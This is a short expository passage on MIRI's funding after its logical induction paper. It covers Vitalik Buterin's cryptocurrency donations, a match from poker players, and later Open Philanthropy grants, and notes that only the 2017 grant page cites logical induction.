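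MIRI's income rose sharply the next year. According to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), the largest gift of the winter drive was $763,970 in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. MIRI had already received an Ethereum donation worth $1.01 million in May 2017, five months before Open Philanthropy's second grant. A group of professional poker players matched another $300,000 in donations. The gifts can't be credited to the paper, because MIRI didn't report the donors' reasons and cryptocurrency prices had soared that year.

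Open Philanthropy's page for its next general grant to MIRI, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, doesn't mention logical induction either. The grant was $2,652,500 over two years from February 2019, including money added that November. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. In 2020 it recommended a further $7,703,750. The 2017 page is the only one of these public explanations that cites logical induction as a reason for giving MIRI more money.
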